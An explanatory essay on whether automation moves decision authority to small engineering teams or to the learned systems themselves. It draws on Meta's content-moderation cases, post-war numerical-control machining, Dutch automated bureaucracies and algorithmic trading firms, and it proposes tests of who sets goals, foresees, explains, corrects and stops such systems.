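# Does automation move control to small engineering teams or to machines?

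## What does it mean for control to move?

Trading firms, social media companies and advertisers used to rely on staff to decide cases one at a time. A trader decided whether to sell, a moderator whether a post broke the rules, and a media buyer where an advertisement would run. Software now decides many of these cases. Much of it consists of *learned systems*, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a person wrote. The staff have lost control of those cases, but it is less clear who has gained it. Some people think a few engineers and executives now decide for everyone else, while others think even the engineers cannot predict or steer what they have built.

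In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed injured and lifeless people, including children, and the caption condemned the attack. Meta, which owns Instagram, uses a program called a classifier to score posts for graphic violence, and its automated systems removed the video because of its score. The user appealed, and the systems rejected the appeal because the classifier's confidence was high. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, no human reviewed the video at either stage. The Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, then selected the case. Meta looked again, said it could not conclusively tell whether the video showed visible internal organs, which its rules prohibited, and restored the video with a warning screen.

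No moderator decided to remove the video. The classifier gave it a score, which is not obviously a decision. After the Hamas attacks of 7 October, people at Meta had lowered the *threshold*, the score above which the system removes a post, so that it would take down more content from Israel and Gaza. They had never seen this video. The Oversight Board thought the lower threshold may have made the error more likely, but did not establish that the post would have stayed up under the old one.

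The answer is plainer in an earlier case, in which Meta wrongly added a cartoon to a media matching bank, a store of known files whose copies software removes automatically. Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board* reports that 215 users appealed against the removals and 98 percent of the appeals succeeded, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board. The software was repeating a wrong decision that employees had made about the cartoon, whereas for the hospital video there was no human decision to repeat.

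### Two views of where the authority went

The *designer-control view* holds that automation moves authority over decisions from many people to a system's designers. These are the engineers who build it, the executives who set its purpose and limits and, in finance, the quants (researchers who build mathematical or machine-learning trading models). The argument is largely that one choice by a designer can change many decisions. An engineer who moves a moderation system's threshold changes the outcome for every post whose score lies between the old value and the new one, while a moderator who changes her mind affects only one post.

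Meta describes its own arrangements in much the same terms. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), it calls its expert teams the "architects" of automated enforcement, who set the policies, train the models, check performance and keep the highest-stakes decisions, such as final rulings on appeals against disabled accounts. A company has reasons to present its staff as being in charge, and the text describes an intended arrangement without showing how often the experts' choices have the effect they wanted. But critics of the industry take a similar view. The research institute DAIR (2023) objected to language that treats AI systems as agents, and argued that the people who build them are accountable. By that standard, the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* is carelessly worded when it says that classifiers "decide what should be left up,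 taken down or sent for human review".

The *lost-control view* starts from the observation that designers can choose a threshold without knowing which posts will cross it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made an early version of this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that the makers of machines that learn can no longer predict how the machines will behave, so nobody can fairly hold the makers responsible or liable for the results. Society, he said, must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. Applied to moderation, his argument would mean that the moderators' authority has passed to nobody in particular.

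Defenders of designer control can reply that people who release an unpredictable system have still chosen to release it, and may foresee its overall results well enough even if they cannot foresee any single case. Critics can respond that some errors show up only in single cases, and that a designer who learns of them from complaints is reacting to the system more than controlling it. Both Matthias and DAIR argue mainly about responsibility, which is separate from control. For example, a court can make a company pay for the output of a system that none of its employees understand.

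Counting jobs will not settle whether control moves to engineers or to machines. If a company dismisses 1,000 moderators and keeps 30 engineers, either view could be right, depending on what the 30 can do. Authority can also move without any change in headcount. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) reviews research in which people keep the formal right to decide while a system's output shapes their attention, confidence and judgment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two such findings. In one experiment, people who were shown a model's score anchored on it and became no more accurate, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions widened. In a 1999 study, flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

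### How people build and run a learned system

The two views disagree about a process with several stages, and people make choices in most of them. A classifier for violent images is one example.

Designers begin by choosing an *objective*, the quantity that training should increase. For a classifier, this is usually some measure of agreement with correct answers. The choice matters because a quantity that is easy to measure may not reflect what the company wants. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a city where snow falls on 25 days in a century. A program that predicts "no snow" every day is right 99.93 percent of the time but has no predictive value. Forbidden posts are also rare compared with permitted ones, so a designer who chose plain accuracy as the objective could get a classifier that removes nothing.

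The *training data* come next. Here they are past posts, each labelled as violating or acceptable. People choose which posts to collect, who labels them and under what instructions. If the labellers apply a ban on visible internal organs literally, the labels will not reflect any exception for users who post such footage to condemn the violence.

The *model* is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers choose its general form, and training fills in the values. In each round, the program computes predictions for a batch of examples and compares them with the labels. The size of the mismatch is the *loss*. A procedure called backpropagation works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and the program adjusts each one slightly in that direction. After many rounds, the loss stops falling and training ends. The lost-control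 view relies mainly on this stage, because nobody picks the final values and, in a large model, no engineer can read them as a set of rules.

The trained classifier gives each new post a score between 0 and 1, and the threshold determines what action follows from that score. According to Google's glossary, a human chooses the threshold; it is not learned in training. In the glossary's example, a patient who scores 0.95 for a disease is diagnosed with it if the threshold is 0.94 but not if it is 0.97, even though the patient and the model are the same. Lowering a threshold removes more posts that break the rules but also more that don't, a tradeoff Meta accepted after 7 October.

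Systems that rank items need a further choice. A feed may predict several outcomes for each post, and people then set *weights*, numbers that fix how much each predicted outcome counts. (Engineers also use the word for a model's parameters, which are a different thing.) X, the social network once called Twitter, describes its For You feed in this way: a model predicts the probabilities of different kinds of engagement, and the final score is a weighted combination of them. For two outcomes the arithmetic is

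score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply).

In an invented example, post A has a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, while post B has a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.04 chance of a reply. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 2, A scores 0.22 and B scores 0.13, so A ranks higher. If somebody raises the weight of a reply to 10, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.45, so B ranks higher even though the predictions haven't changed. X reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb from the system, which leaves the weights among the few places where a person can still adjust the ranking directly.

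*Limits* restrict what a system may do, whatever the score. A trading firm can cap the size of a position. During the same crisis, Meta withheld the "strikes" that normally follow a removal through a matching bank, so that users would not lose their accounts over automated mistakes. A system can also be limited because nobody built a particular option. The Oversight Board observed that Meta's automated systems did not appear to have a setting for putting a warning screen on graphic footage that condemned violence. Meta later judged this milder remedy to be the right one.

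Once the system runs, people need to *monitor* and *override* it. Monitoring again involves a choice of measure. Meta's *False Positive Volume* says the company counts wrongful enforcement actions, partly to see whether a change to an automated system has caused more mistakes. The count can rise even if the system stays just as precise. If 90 percent of removals are correct, one million removals include 100,000 errors and three million include 300,000. An override may reverse a single outcome or switch off the whole system. Its value depends on who can use it. The user in the hospital case had a right to appeal, but the appeal went back to the classifier.

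No one chooses the values of the parameters or the score of any particular post. Whether the choices people make around them amount to control depends on what "control" means.

### Control, power and decision authority

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that depend on luck, such as a lottery win. Control in this sense requires four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to cope with whatever happens in the environment (the "requisite variety" of cybernetics); and subordinates or subsystems whose goals fit those of whoever holds control.

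Such control does not require handling each case individually. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. Control also depends on who holds it and at what level. In Chin and colleagues' running example, a delivery company sets and achieves goals about parcels arriving on time, while a driver sets and achieves goals about handling the truck. The company may be in control at its level without knowing how the driver takes a corner. Control depends on the goal as well. Chin and colleagues write it as a function *f(g, s)*, which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. The answer for the same system can differ between goals. Meta's lowered threshold arguably served the goal of removing more graphic content but failed the goal of keeping up footage that documents abuses.

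Some people doubt that this kind of control exists. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec's position, from social systems theory, that nobody can command a social system from outside, only disturb it. Chin and colleagues reply that a person who understands how a system responds, and disturbs it in ways that reliably lead where they want, is in control in every sense that matters, if imperfectly. That seems right, though it depends heavily on the word "reliably". They add that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, because disruption is enough. So neither the lost-control view nor the broader argument that people in general could become gradually disempowered requires machines to have purposes of their own.

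Power is different from control. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. They borrow from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship could carry out his own will "despite resistance". The delivery company can have power without control. Suppose it imposes a schedule that its drivers oppose, and they comply because they need the work. The company has power over them, but if the schedule ignores traffic and parcels keep arriving late, it lacks control over delivery times. A driver who completes her round as she planned it has control at her own level but no power over the schedule.

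*Decision authority*, which moderators and traders are supposed to have lost, is narrower than either. It is the ability, both recognised and effective, to decide what happens in a class of cases. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) uses a distinction from organisational economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. A reviewer who must approve whatever the screen recommends has only formal authority. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which someone with no right to approve a decision can shape it by choosing which options or evidence others will see.

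### Five tests

The question "Who is in control?" is too coarse for a trading desk or a feed. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats authority as specific to an action, so one person may have authority to propose, another to approve and a third to stop. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) similarly separates deciding when to use an automated tool, preventing its use, and overseeing how it handles particular cases. Five tests take the same approach and apply equally to trading, moderation and advertising.

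| Test | What a person or team must be able to do | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Choose or change the objective, weights, thresholds or limits | Signing off settings that someone else chose |
| Who can foresee the behaviour? | Say beforehand what the system will do, in single cases or in total | Finding a pattern afterwards |
| Who can explain it? | Give reasons for an outcome that another person can check | Quoting the score |
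| Who can correct it? | Change the outcome, and the later behaviour, when results are wrong | A right to complain |
| Who can stop it? | Halt the system in time to matter | A switch that staff lack the time or standing to use |

The last column reflects a practical worry about oversight. A person can be in the loop, where they approve each decision, on the loop, where they handle exceptions, or over the loop, where they set objectives and review totals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approving each decision as the strongest but slowest arrangement, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Overseers need to know that they may override the system, and they need to be able to do so without harming their careers.

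The designer-control view implies that a small, identifiable group can set the system's goal, correct it and stop it. The lost-control view implies that nobody can foresee or explain what the system does, which makes it harder to correct. Both could be partly true. A defender of designer control can accept that nobody can explain the system, since shepherds control sheep without being able to explain their behavior. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people can correct a system whose behavior they cannot foresee.

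Different people can pass different tests, as the hospital video illustrates. Meta's staff set the goal by writing the rule and lowering the threshold. Nobody could have predicted that this particular video would be affected, but the decision to withhold strikes suggests that the company expected some mistakes. The systems produced a high score as an explanation, but the people who later examined the video could not confirm that it contained the feature the rule prohibited. The user could not correct the outcome alone. The Oversight Board could once the appeal reached it, and its selection of the case was enough to make Meta reverse its decision. Meta also added a copy of the video to a matching bank so that identical videos would stay up behind a warning screen, but this did nothing for other footage that the classifier might misjudge. Only Meta could raise the threshold again, and by 11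 December it had not done so.

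## Why did earlier automation shift decisions from front-line staff to system designers?

The strongest evidence that automation moves control to designers comes from machines and software that followed rules people had written. In American machine shops after the Second World War, and in Dutch government offices from the 1960s, automation gave programmers and system designers many of the decisions that skilled staff had made case by case. However, staff kept more of these decisions than managers had planned, and it is less clear which designers were in charge.

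### Two ways to automate a machine tool

In the 1940s, machinists cut metal into parts using hand-operated machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines. They chose how fast the tools cut, which determined how much the shop produced in a day. Machinists often limited their output, a practice known as pacing, to protect their piece rates or to make work last when they feared layoffs.

In *Forces of Production* (first published in 1984), the historian David Noble (2011) describes two ways of automating machining. In record-playback, which General Electric (GE) demonstrated in 1947, a machinist made one part while a tape recorded the machine's movements. The machine then replayed the tape to make copies, accurate to a thousandth of an inch. In numerical control, which engineers at MIT demonstrated in 1952, nobody had to make a first part. A programmer turned the engineering drawing into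 a mathematical description, then into a path for the cutting tool, and finally into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions on a tape. The programmer therefore made the decisions that a machinist made in record-playback.

GE stopped promoting record-playback after 1949, and numerical control won, partly because the US Air Force wanted aircraft parts too complex for any machinist to cut by hand, and therefore to record. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959 and paid for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories, so the contractors had little reason to worry about cost. Record-playback also had technical faults: it reproduced any error in the original and added more on playback. GE's engineers ran out of money before they had dealt with customers' complaints.

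Noble thinks that managers' desire for control also mattered. An engineer from a machine tool company told GE that he wanted "the machine to do what I tell it, not what I do". Earl Troup of GE recalled that record-playback left the machinist in control of cutting speeds and output, while numerical control gave that control to management, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" GE had reason to care about control because machinists had led the biggest strike in the company's history in 1946. Its engineers did not tell the union about the automation project.

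It is unclear how much this motive counted. The engineers were remembering events from about thirty years earlier, and Noble (1979) says in *Social Choice in Machine Design* that he emphasises control mainly because other accounts leave it out. A specialist in numerical control wrote to The New York Review of Books that the argument did not work for the machine tool industry at all. The Air Force's money and specifications might have produced the same result even if no manager had minded pacing. There is better evidence for what managers hoped to gain once they had the machines. They expected to set piece rates from the running time of the tape, hire less skilled operators, and end pacing. The sociologist Earl Lundgren surveyed Midwestern shops in the 1960s and found that every company wanted to move as much planning and control as possible from the shop to the office.

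Record-playback would also have moved decisions from many people to a few, but those few would have been machinists. One GE manager called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", because a company could record its best machinists at work and hire cheaper operators for the rest.

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman had already argued that managers separate the planning of work, which he called conception, from its execution, so that workers carry out other people's plans. Numerical control looks like a clear example, since a programmer plans the cut and an operator loads the metal and presses a button. Noble agreed that managers wanted this separation, but thought Braverman tended to assume they had achieved it.

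### What the machinists kept

In practice the machines could not run by themselves, because tapes contained mistakes, cutting tools wore down and castings varied. John Glavin, who operated a $300,000 boring mill at Westinghouse, described a tape that moved the table sideways while a drill was still seven inches deep in the metal. The machine threw the drill fifty feet down the shop and knocked off his helper's hat, and Glavin decided that he should learn to read the tapes.

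Operators therefore needed a dial to override the programmed speed, and the same dial let them go back to setting their own pace. Noble reports that in some shops the dials all stood at 70 or 80 percent of the programmed rate, which people called the "70 percent syndrome". Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 percent. Others locked the dials, but then operators could not make the adjustments needed to produce usable parts. Programmers now planned the work, but managers still needed operators to correct the plans. Many firms that had put unskilled people on the machines soon raised the job's grade or pay.

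How much the operators could correct depended on the employer as well as the machine. Noble compared a GE plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which had about as many employees and the same types of computerised machine tools. At Lynn, only supervisors and programmers could edit a program. At Kongsberg, the operators routinely changed the order of operations or restructured the whole program, and a programmer then approved the new version for the program library. The Norwegian metalworkers' union was strong and had hired a government computing centre to study the technology. Noble says Kongsberg was unusual even for Norway. Still, the comparison suggests that automation let managers move authority to the office, and that a strong union could partly prevent this.

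Discretion over how to run a machine is also of little use to workers who have lost their jobs. *Automation After the Assembly Line* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) reports that computerised machine tools have been replacing semi-skilled manufacturing workers in the United States since the 1970s.

### From street level to system level

Government offices are in one way a better test, because software can decide a benefit claim without an operator. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, studied Dutch agencies that make thousands of similar decisions about individuals. They began with street-level bureaucrats, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over what each citizen gets.

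The officials who awarded student grants fitted this description. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. Printing standard letters required standard categories of decision, and sorting applicants into those categories required a standard method of assessment. That method determined which facts applicants had to give on a form. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 law then set out the assessment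 in detail, and form processors replaced the officials. The computer made the decisions, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a *screen-level bureaucracy*.

In a *system-level bureaucracy*, even the form processors disappear. From about 1996, the student grants agency increasingly had applicants enter their own data and took other data, such as parents' incomes, from other agencies' computers. The remaining staff built and linked systems, managed the process, or answered questions and complaints, but none handled ordinary cases.

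Dutch traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning. If the officer issued a ticket and the driver did not pay, a prosecutor and then a judge looked at the circumstances again. Under the system introduced in 1990, a camera photographs the number plate and a computer at a central collection agency sends a fixed fine. A prosecutor sees the case only if the driver appeals.

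Even when a computer applied the rules, someone still had to decide what the law meant. Bovens and Zouridis argue that this discretion passed from front-line staff to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who define vague terms and turn statutes into decision trees. For example, designers had to translate the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm. An administrative court later rejected their interpretation, which shows that they had made a choice about the law and that a court could overrule it.

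Some of the officials' discretion passed to the legislature rather than to system designers. A prosecutor could once reduce a fine if a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law does not permit this, so a programmer who leaves out that exception is following the statute. But Bovens and Zouridis add that politicians approved the legal changes and the computer budgets without openly debating whether they wanted this kind of agency.

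They limited their claim to large agencies that apply "if this, then that" rules, and left open whether it would extend to teaching, nursing or policing. Moderation and advertising also involve large numbers of decisions, but a rule against graphic violence is much harder to write as a decision tree than a speed limit is.

### Later evidence on what staff keep

Zouridis and Bovens returned to the subject in *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), which reports that computers decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Officials handled the rest, but the software's risk rules selected many of those cases.

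The revision added data analysts to the group that had gained discretion. These analysts search the decision system's records for patterns, such as signs of fraud, and suggest ways to nudge citizens' behaviour, but they do not build the system. Software developers had also gained more freedom. Agencies had grown wary of large, centrally planned IT projects after several expensive failures, and some let small teams propose their own improvements.

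Zouridis and colleagues also qualified the claim that front-line staff lose their discretion. In complicated areas of law, officials can still influence a result by how they enter the facts. An official who cannot change an income limit may still have to judge whether a loan from a relative is income. Zouridis and colleagues cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who concluded in 2007 that computers had hidden the discretion of operational staff more than they had moved it. If so, managers who look only at the system's records may think they have more control than they do.

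De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, tried to measure this loss of discretion by surveying 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority, 82 of whom used a system called INSPECT. An inspector entered observations, the system produced a verdict, and the inspector needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. The 82 felt slightly less free than their colleagues (a standardised effect of −0.086), but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. They also described themselves as stricter about rules and, more surprisingly, as more attentive to the opinions of others, such as fellow inspectors. Their sense of having less discretion did not explain either difference. The survey compared two groups at one moment, so the inspectors may have differed before INSPECT arrived, and it measured how free they felt rather than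 how often their own judgment prevailed. It gives only weak support to the idea that automation reduces staff discretion, at least where a person still makes the visit.

### Executives or engineers?

"Designers" covers both the executive who approves a system and the engineer who builds it, and their interests can differ. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole developed the distinction between formal and real authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a superior has the right to choose a project, but a subordinate may know more about the options. If the superior finds out which option suits her best, she chooses it. If only the subordinate finds out, she accepts his recommendation, provided their interests are close enough.

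Suppose the superior is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate, independently, with probability *e*. The subordinate's choice prevails with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose an executive understands one technical proposal in five and her engineer understands nine in ten. The engineer effectively decides the proposals that only the engineer understands, which are 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of the total, even though the executive keeps the right to decide them all. The executive effectively decides an even smaller share if she has too many proposals to study.

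According to Zouridis and colleagues, the agency that collects Dutch traffic fines housed a small group of developers in a building a short walk away and left them free to think of new applications. Management formally decided whether to adopt their ideas, but in practice the developers steered much of the software's development. Lundgren similarly found programmers in machine shops "exercising increasing power". A foreman in Connecticut admitted to Noble and his fellow interviewers that he could not start the machines he supervised, but said it didn't matter because he knew whom to call.

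Executives keep more real authority over questions they can judge without technical knowledge. In April 2019 the Dutch agriculture minister announced that she had stopped development of INSPECT because it cost too much and its managers had run it badly. She did not need to know how the software reached a verdict. By the tests of control set out earlier, executives in these cases could choose broad goals and stop a project, while engineers were better able to explain and correct the system. An executive who wants a particular correction depends on engineers to tell her whether it is possible and whether they have made it.

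### Many hands

The engineers may not be a small or united group either. Nick Seaver, an anthropologist who studied the makers of music recommendation systems, argued in *Knowing Algorithms* that a large algorithmic system consists of people as well as code, with hundreds of people continually adjusting and replacing its parts. On this view, it can be misleading to assume that designers all want the same thing, just as it can be with clerks.

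The older cases give him some support. Programmers in aircraft factories had their own numerical control languages, which were simpler and suited their work, but their superiors made them adopt one the Air Force favoured. From 1961, a consortium of the Air Force, the aircraft industry's association and large manufacturers developed that language, and most metalworking firms could not afford to join. The programmers had gained authority from the machinists but lost some to people outside the factory.

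Several organisations handle Dutch child benefit. A municipality registers a birth, the Social Insurance Bank's computer prepares an application and usually decides it, and the result goes to another agency, which works out whether the family should get a supplement. An error at the start can affect every later decision. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, staff sometimes could not delete the code for a decision that the agency had withdrawn, and could only attach a note saying it was wrong. Spreading the work across many teams made mistakes hard to correct, even though none of the software had learned from data.

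Those who think designers hold control can argue that the number of people involved matters less than what they are allowed to change. If 1,000 engineers adjust parts of a feed to raise a metric that one executive chose, she may still hold most of the authority over the feed's goal. This argument fits a company with a clear hierarchy better than a chain of public agencies with separate duties. Even in a company, it holds only if someone can tell how the adjustments combine.

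### Rules that somebody could read

The argument that earlier automation gave control to designers depends on designers having written the rules and being able to read them. A court could reject the official interpretation of travel expenses because somebody had chosen it and put it into the algorithm. A designer who defines "income" for a grants system can list in advance which kinds of applicant will gain or lose.

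This was not fully true even of older software. In the child benefit and tax systems, Zouridis and colleagues found the decision rules "virtually untraceable". Staff had added to the programs for years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the administrative process. But people had written each rule, so enough patient work might have recovered them. With a learned system, there may be no written rule to recover. Its designers' choices can still affect far more people than any clerk's, but the designers lose the grants designer's ability to say beforehand which cases a choice will change. Zouridis and colleagues left artificial intelligence out of their analysis, so their findings cannot show whether designers keep control without that ability.

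Noble mentions a machine operator who repaired a faulty tape himself by making new holes with a hand punch and filling the wrong ones with bits of paper from the garbage. He could do this because he had learned to read the instructions that the holes encoded. By contrast, an engineer who wants a classifier to allow one hospital video cannot look up the parameter that made the classifier reject it. She can make an exception for that video, as Meta did, or retrain the classifier and then test what else has changed.

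## Who decides in automated trading?

Trading firms use both software with written rules and machine-learning systems. Hansen and Borch (2021) explain in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine-learning-driven finance* that in older automated trading, human traders described their strategies and developers turned them into code. A firm that uses machine learning lets the system find the strategy. People don't decide each trade in either case, and the trades happen too fast for anyone to do so. People decide which programs may trade, how much money the programs may use and when to switch them off.

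### From research to order

An automated trade begins with a researcher looking for a *signal*, a piece of data that helps predict a price. She might suspect that a share tends to rise when buy orders outnumber sell orders. She checks this with a *backtest*, which calculates what the firm would have earned by trading on the signal in the past. People make the decisions at this stage and can take weeks over them.

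A *model* then combines many signals into a forecast. A linear regression multiplies each signal by a number and adds up the results, so the researcher can see from those numbers how much each signal matters. She can't do this with a deep neural network, which passes the signals through many layers of calculation.

The firm still has to decide how much to buy. One textbook rule is

position = forecast return ÷ (risk aversion × variance of the return).

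The variance measures how widely the return tends to vary, and risk aversion is a number that people choose. If the forecast return is 0.001 (a tenth of a percent), the variance is 0.0001 and risk aversion is 0.00001 per dollar, for example, the position is $1 million. If a manager doubles risk aversion, every position falls by half. She can also cap any single position, for instance at $800,000, whatever the forecast. She can change both settings without understanding the model.

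Another program, called an *execution algorithm*, carries out the order. Buying a million dollars' worth of shares at once could push up the price, so the algorithm splits the purchase into small orders and chooses when and where to send them. The American trading firm Jane Street handles thousands of trades within milliseconds, according to Mint's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month*. If something goes wrong, staff or an automatic check can trigger a *kill switch*, which cancels the firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. It does not undo completed trades, so the firm may be left with unwanted positions.

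Human monitoring is much slower than automated trading. Hansen and Borch interviewed the head of a risk team at a European clearing bank, which settles its clients' trades and lends them money to trade. His team had built a neural network to spot unusual trading. If a client that normally made one trade a second suddenly made 10,000, he would telephone to ask whether everything was okay, but the trades would already have happened.

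### What one researcher could change

Two Sigma, a hedge fund company that manages more than $60 billion, uses models to forecast how securities will perform. In September 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, accused Jian Wu, a former researcher at the company, of secretly changing at least 14 of these models between November 2021 and August 2023. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu claimed that the models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them effectively copy other Two Sigma models.

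Suppose two models each recommend buying $1 million of the same share. If one is a copy of the other, the firm unknowingly puts $2 million behind a single forecast rather than two independent ones. The SEC alleges that Wu's changes caused Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended. Some clients gained, while others suffered at least $165 million in harm, which Two Sigma repaid. Wu allegedly received millions of dollars in extra pay because his models looked better than they were.

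Federal prosecutors also charged Wu and said he was a fugitive, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). If the allegations are true, one researcher altered a large firm's trading for 21 months without placing an order himself. To do the same, a human trader would have had to make many bad trades, and colleagues could have seen each of them.

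The case gives less support to the view that automation puts executives in charge. *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) describes an earlier SEC order alleging that employees noticed weaknesses in the firm's models and that the firm took four years to address them. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the allegations. Its executives had the formal authority to decide how the models worked, but according to the SEC, Wu had the real authority. Still, the executives could have restricted who could change the models, and nothing about machine learning prevented them from doing so.

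### A small firm with a large income

Jane Street made $39.6 billion in net trading revenue in 2025 with about 3,500 employees, according to Finance News Network's *Jane Street Sets New Trading Revenue Record*. That is about $11.3 million per employee. JPMorgan, one of Wall Street's largest banks, made $35.8 billion from trading, and the rival trading firms Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading made a little over $12 billion each. Jane Street's total includes gains on long-term investments, such as its stake in the AI company Anthropic, so not all of it came from fast trading.

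These figures show that a small group can earn an enormous amount from markets, but not who in the group decides or how much its programs decide. The group is not shrinking either. *Jane Street's UK pay* (McMurray, 2026) reports that Jane Street's British business added more than 100 people in its latest accounts and now has 790. So far, automation seems to have made each employee's work more valuable to the firm without making employees unnecessary.

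Jane Street's response to a bad month is better evidence of human control. The firm lost about $15 billion in July 2026, though it had still made over $40 billion in the year to the end of that month. The loss came partly from an investment in the hedge fund Situational Awareness and partly from bets on Asian shares. IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* reports that the firm's usual hedges, positions meant to offset such losses, did not work. Turner Batty, a partner, told staff that the firm had closed much of its risk in the areas where it lost money and had reduced it in other strategies. So although people could not prevent the loss, they could change what the firm did next. However, the investment in Situational Awareness was a stake in another company, so its failure is weak evidence of whether people can control learned systems.

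Jane Street and India's market regulator disagree about what the firm meant its trades to do. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the firm of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. SEBI alleges that Jane Street held the index up artificially by buying large amounts of the shares in it, and futures on them, while building a much larger bet in options that the index would fall. SEBI put the unlawful gains at 48.43 billion rupees, roughly $570 million, and barred the firm from the market. It lifted the ban after Jane Street placed that sum in escrow, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*.

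Jane Street denies manipulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). When SEBI issued its order, the firm told employees that it had been doing ordinary index arbitrage, profiting from gaps between the price of an index and the prices of its parts. It also points to two 2024 reviews, one by India's National Stock Exchange and one by a SEBI department, that reportedly found no evidence of manipulation. The reviews covered 16 and 17 of the 27 months in SEBI's order, according to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*.

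No tribunal has decided whether Jane Street broke the law. The latest hearings, before the Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026, were about whether SEBI must hand over more documents, including trading records that show the other side of each trade. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* reports that the tribunal has finished hearing arguments on that question and will rule on 21 October.

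The Jane Street case would be an example of designer control whether people at the firm used fast trading to move an index where they wanted it, as SEBI alleges, or to correct prices, as the firm says. In the reported arguments, neither side blames software for acting on its own. Two official reviews and a later investigation reached different conclusions about overlapping sets of trades, which suggests that it is hard for outsiders to tell what a trading strategy was for.

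### Models that their makers cannot explain

The best evidence for the lost-control view comes from sociologists who have spent time with the people building these systems. Hansen and Borch draw on 182 interviews in the finance industry from late 2017 to late 2020, including 45 with people who used machine learning for investment, trading or risk management. They argue that firms adopt machine learning to reduce uncertainty about what the market will do, but in doing so take on what they call *critical model uncertainty*, the inability to explain how and why a model reaches its predictions.

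This matters in practice because of *overfitting*, in which a model relies on accidental patterns in its training data that won't recur. Suppose a bank's shares happened to rise on most rainy Tuesdays over ten years. A model that used this pattern could "predict" those ten years very well and lose money afterward. Researchers look for overfitting by testing the model on data it has not seen. If they also understand the model, they can notice that it relies on rain and reject it. With an opaque network they have only the test results, and financial markets change quickly enough that last year's results may be a poor guide. Twelve of the 45 people who used machine learning mentioned overfitting as a problem.

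Some interviewees doubted that their colleagues knew what they were doing. A software developer who had worked at a fast-trading firm in Chicago described people trying to rebuild machine-learning strategies that had made money elsewhere. He said the rebuilt strategies seldom worked and compared the results to tossing a coin.

Other firms commit themselves to neural networks and try to understand them afterwards. *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability* (Borch and Min, 2022) examines one trading firm's efforts to explain the predictions of its deep neural network. Borch and Min found that staff partly treated the system like a person and partly adapted their thinking to it, and they compare the relationship to companionship between species. The comparison allows for some control, such as a shepherd has over a dog. But the firm was already prepared to act on the predictions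 its staff were trying to explain.

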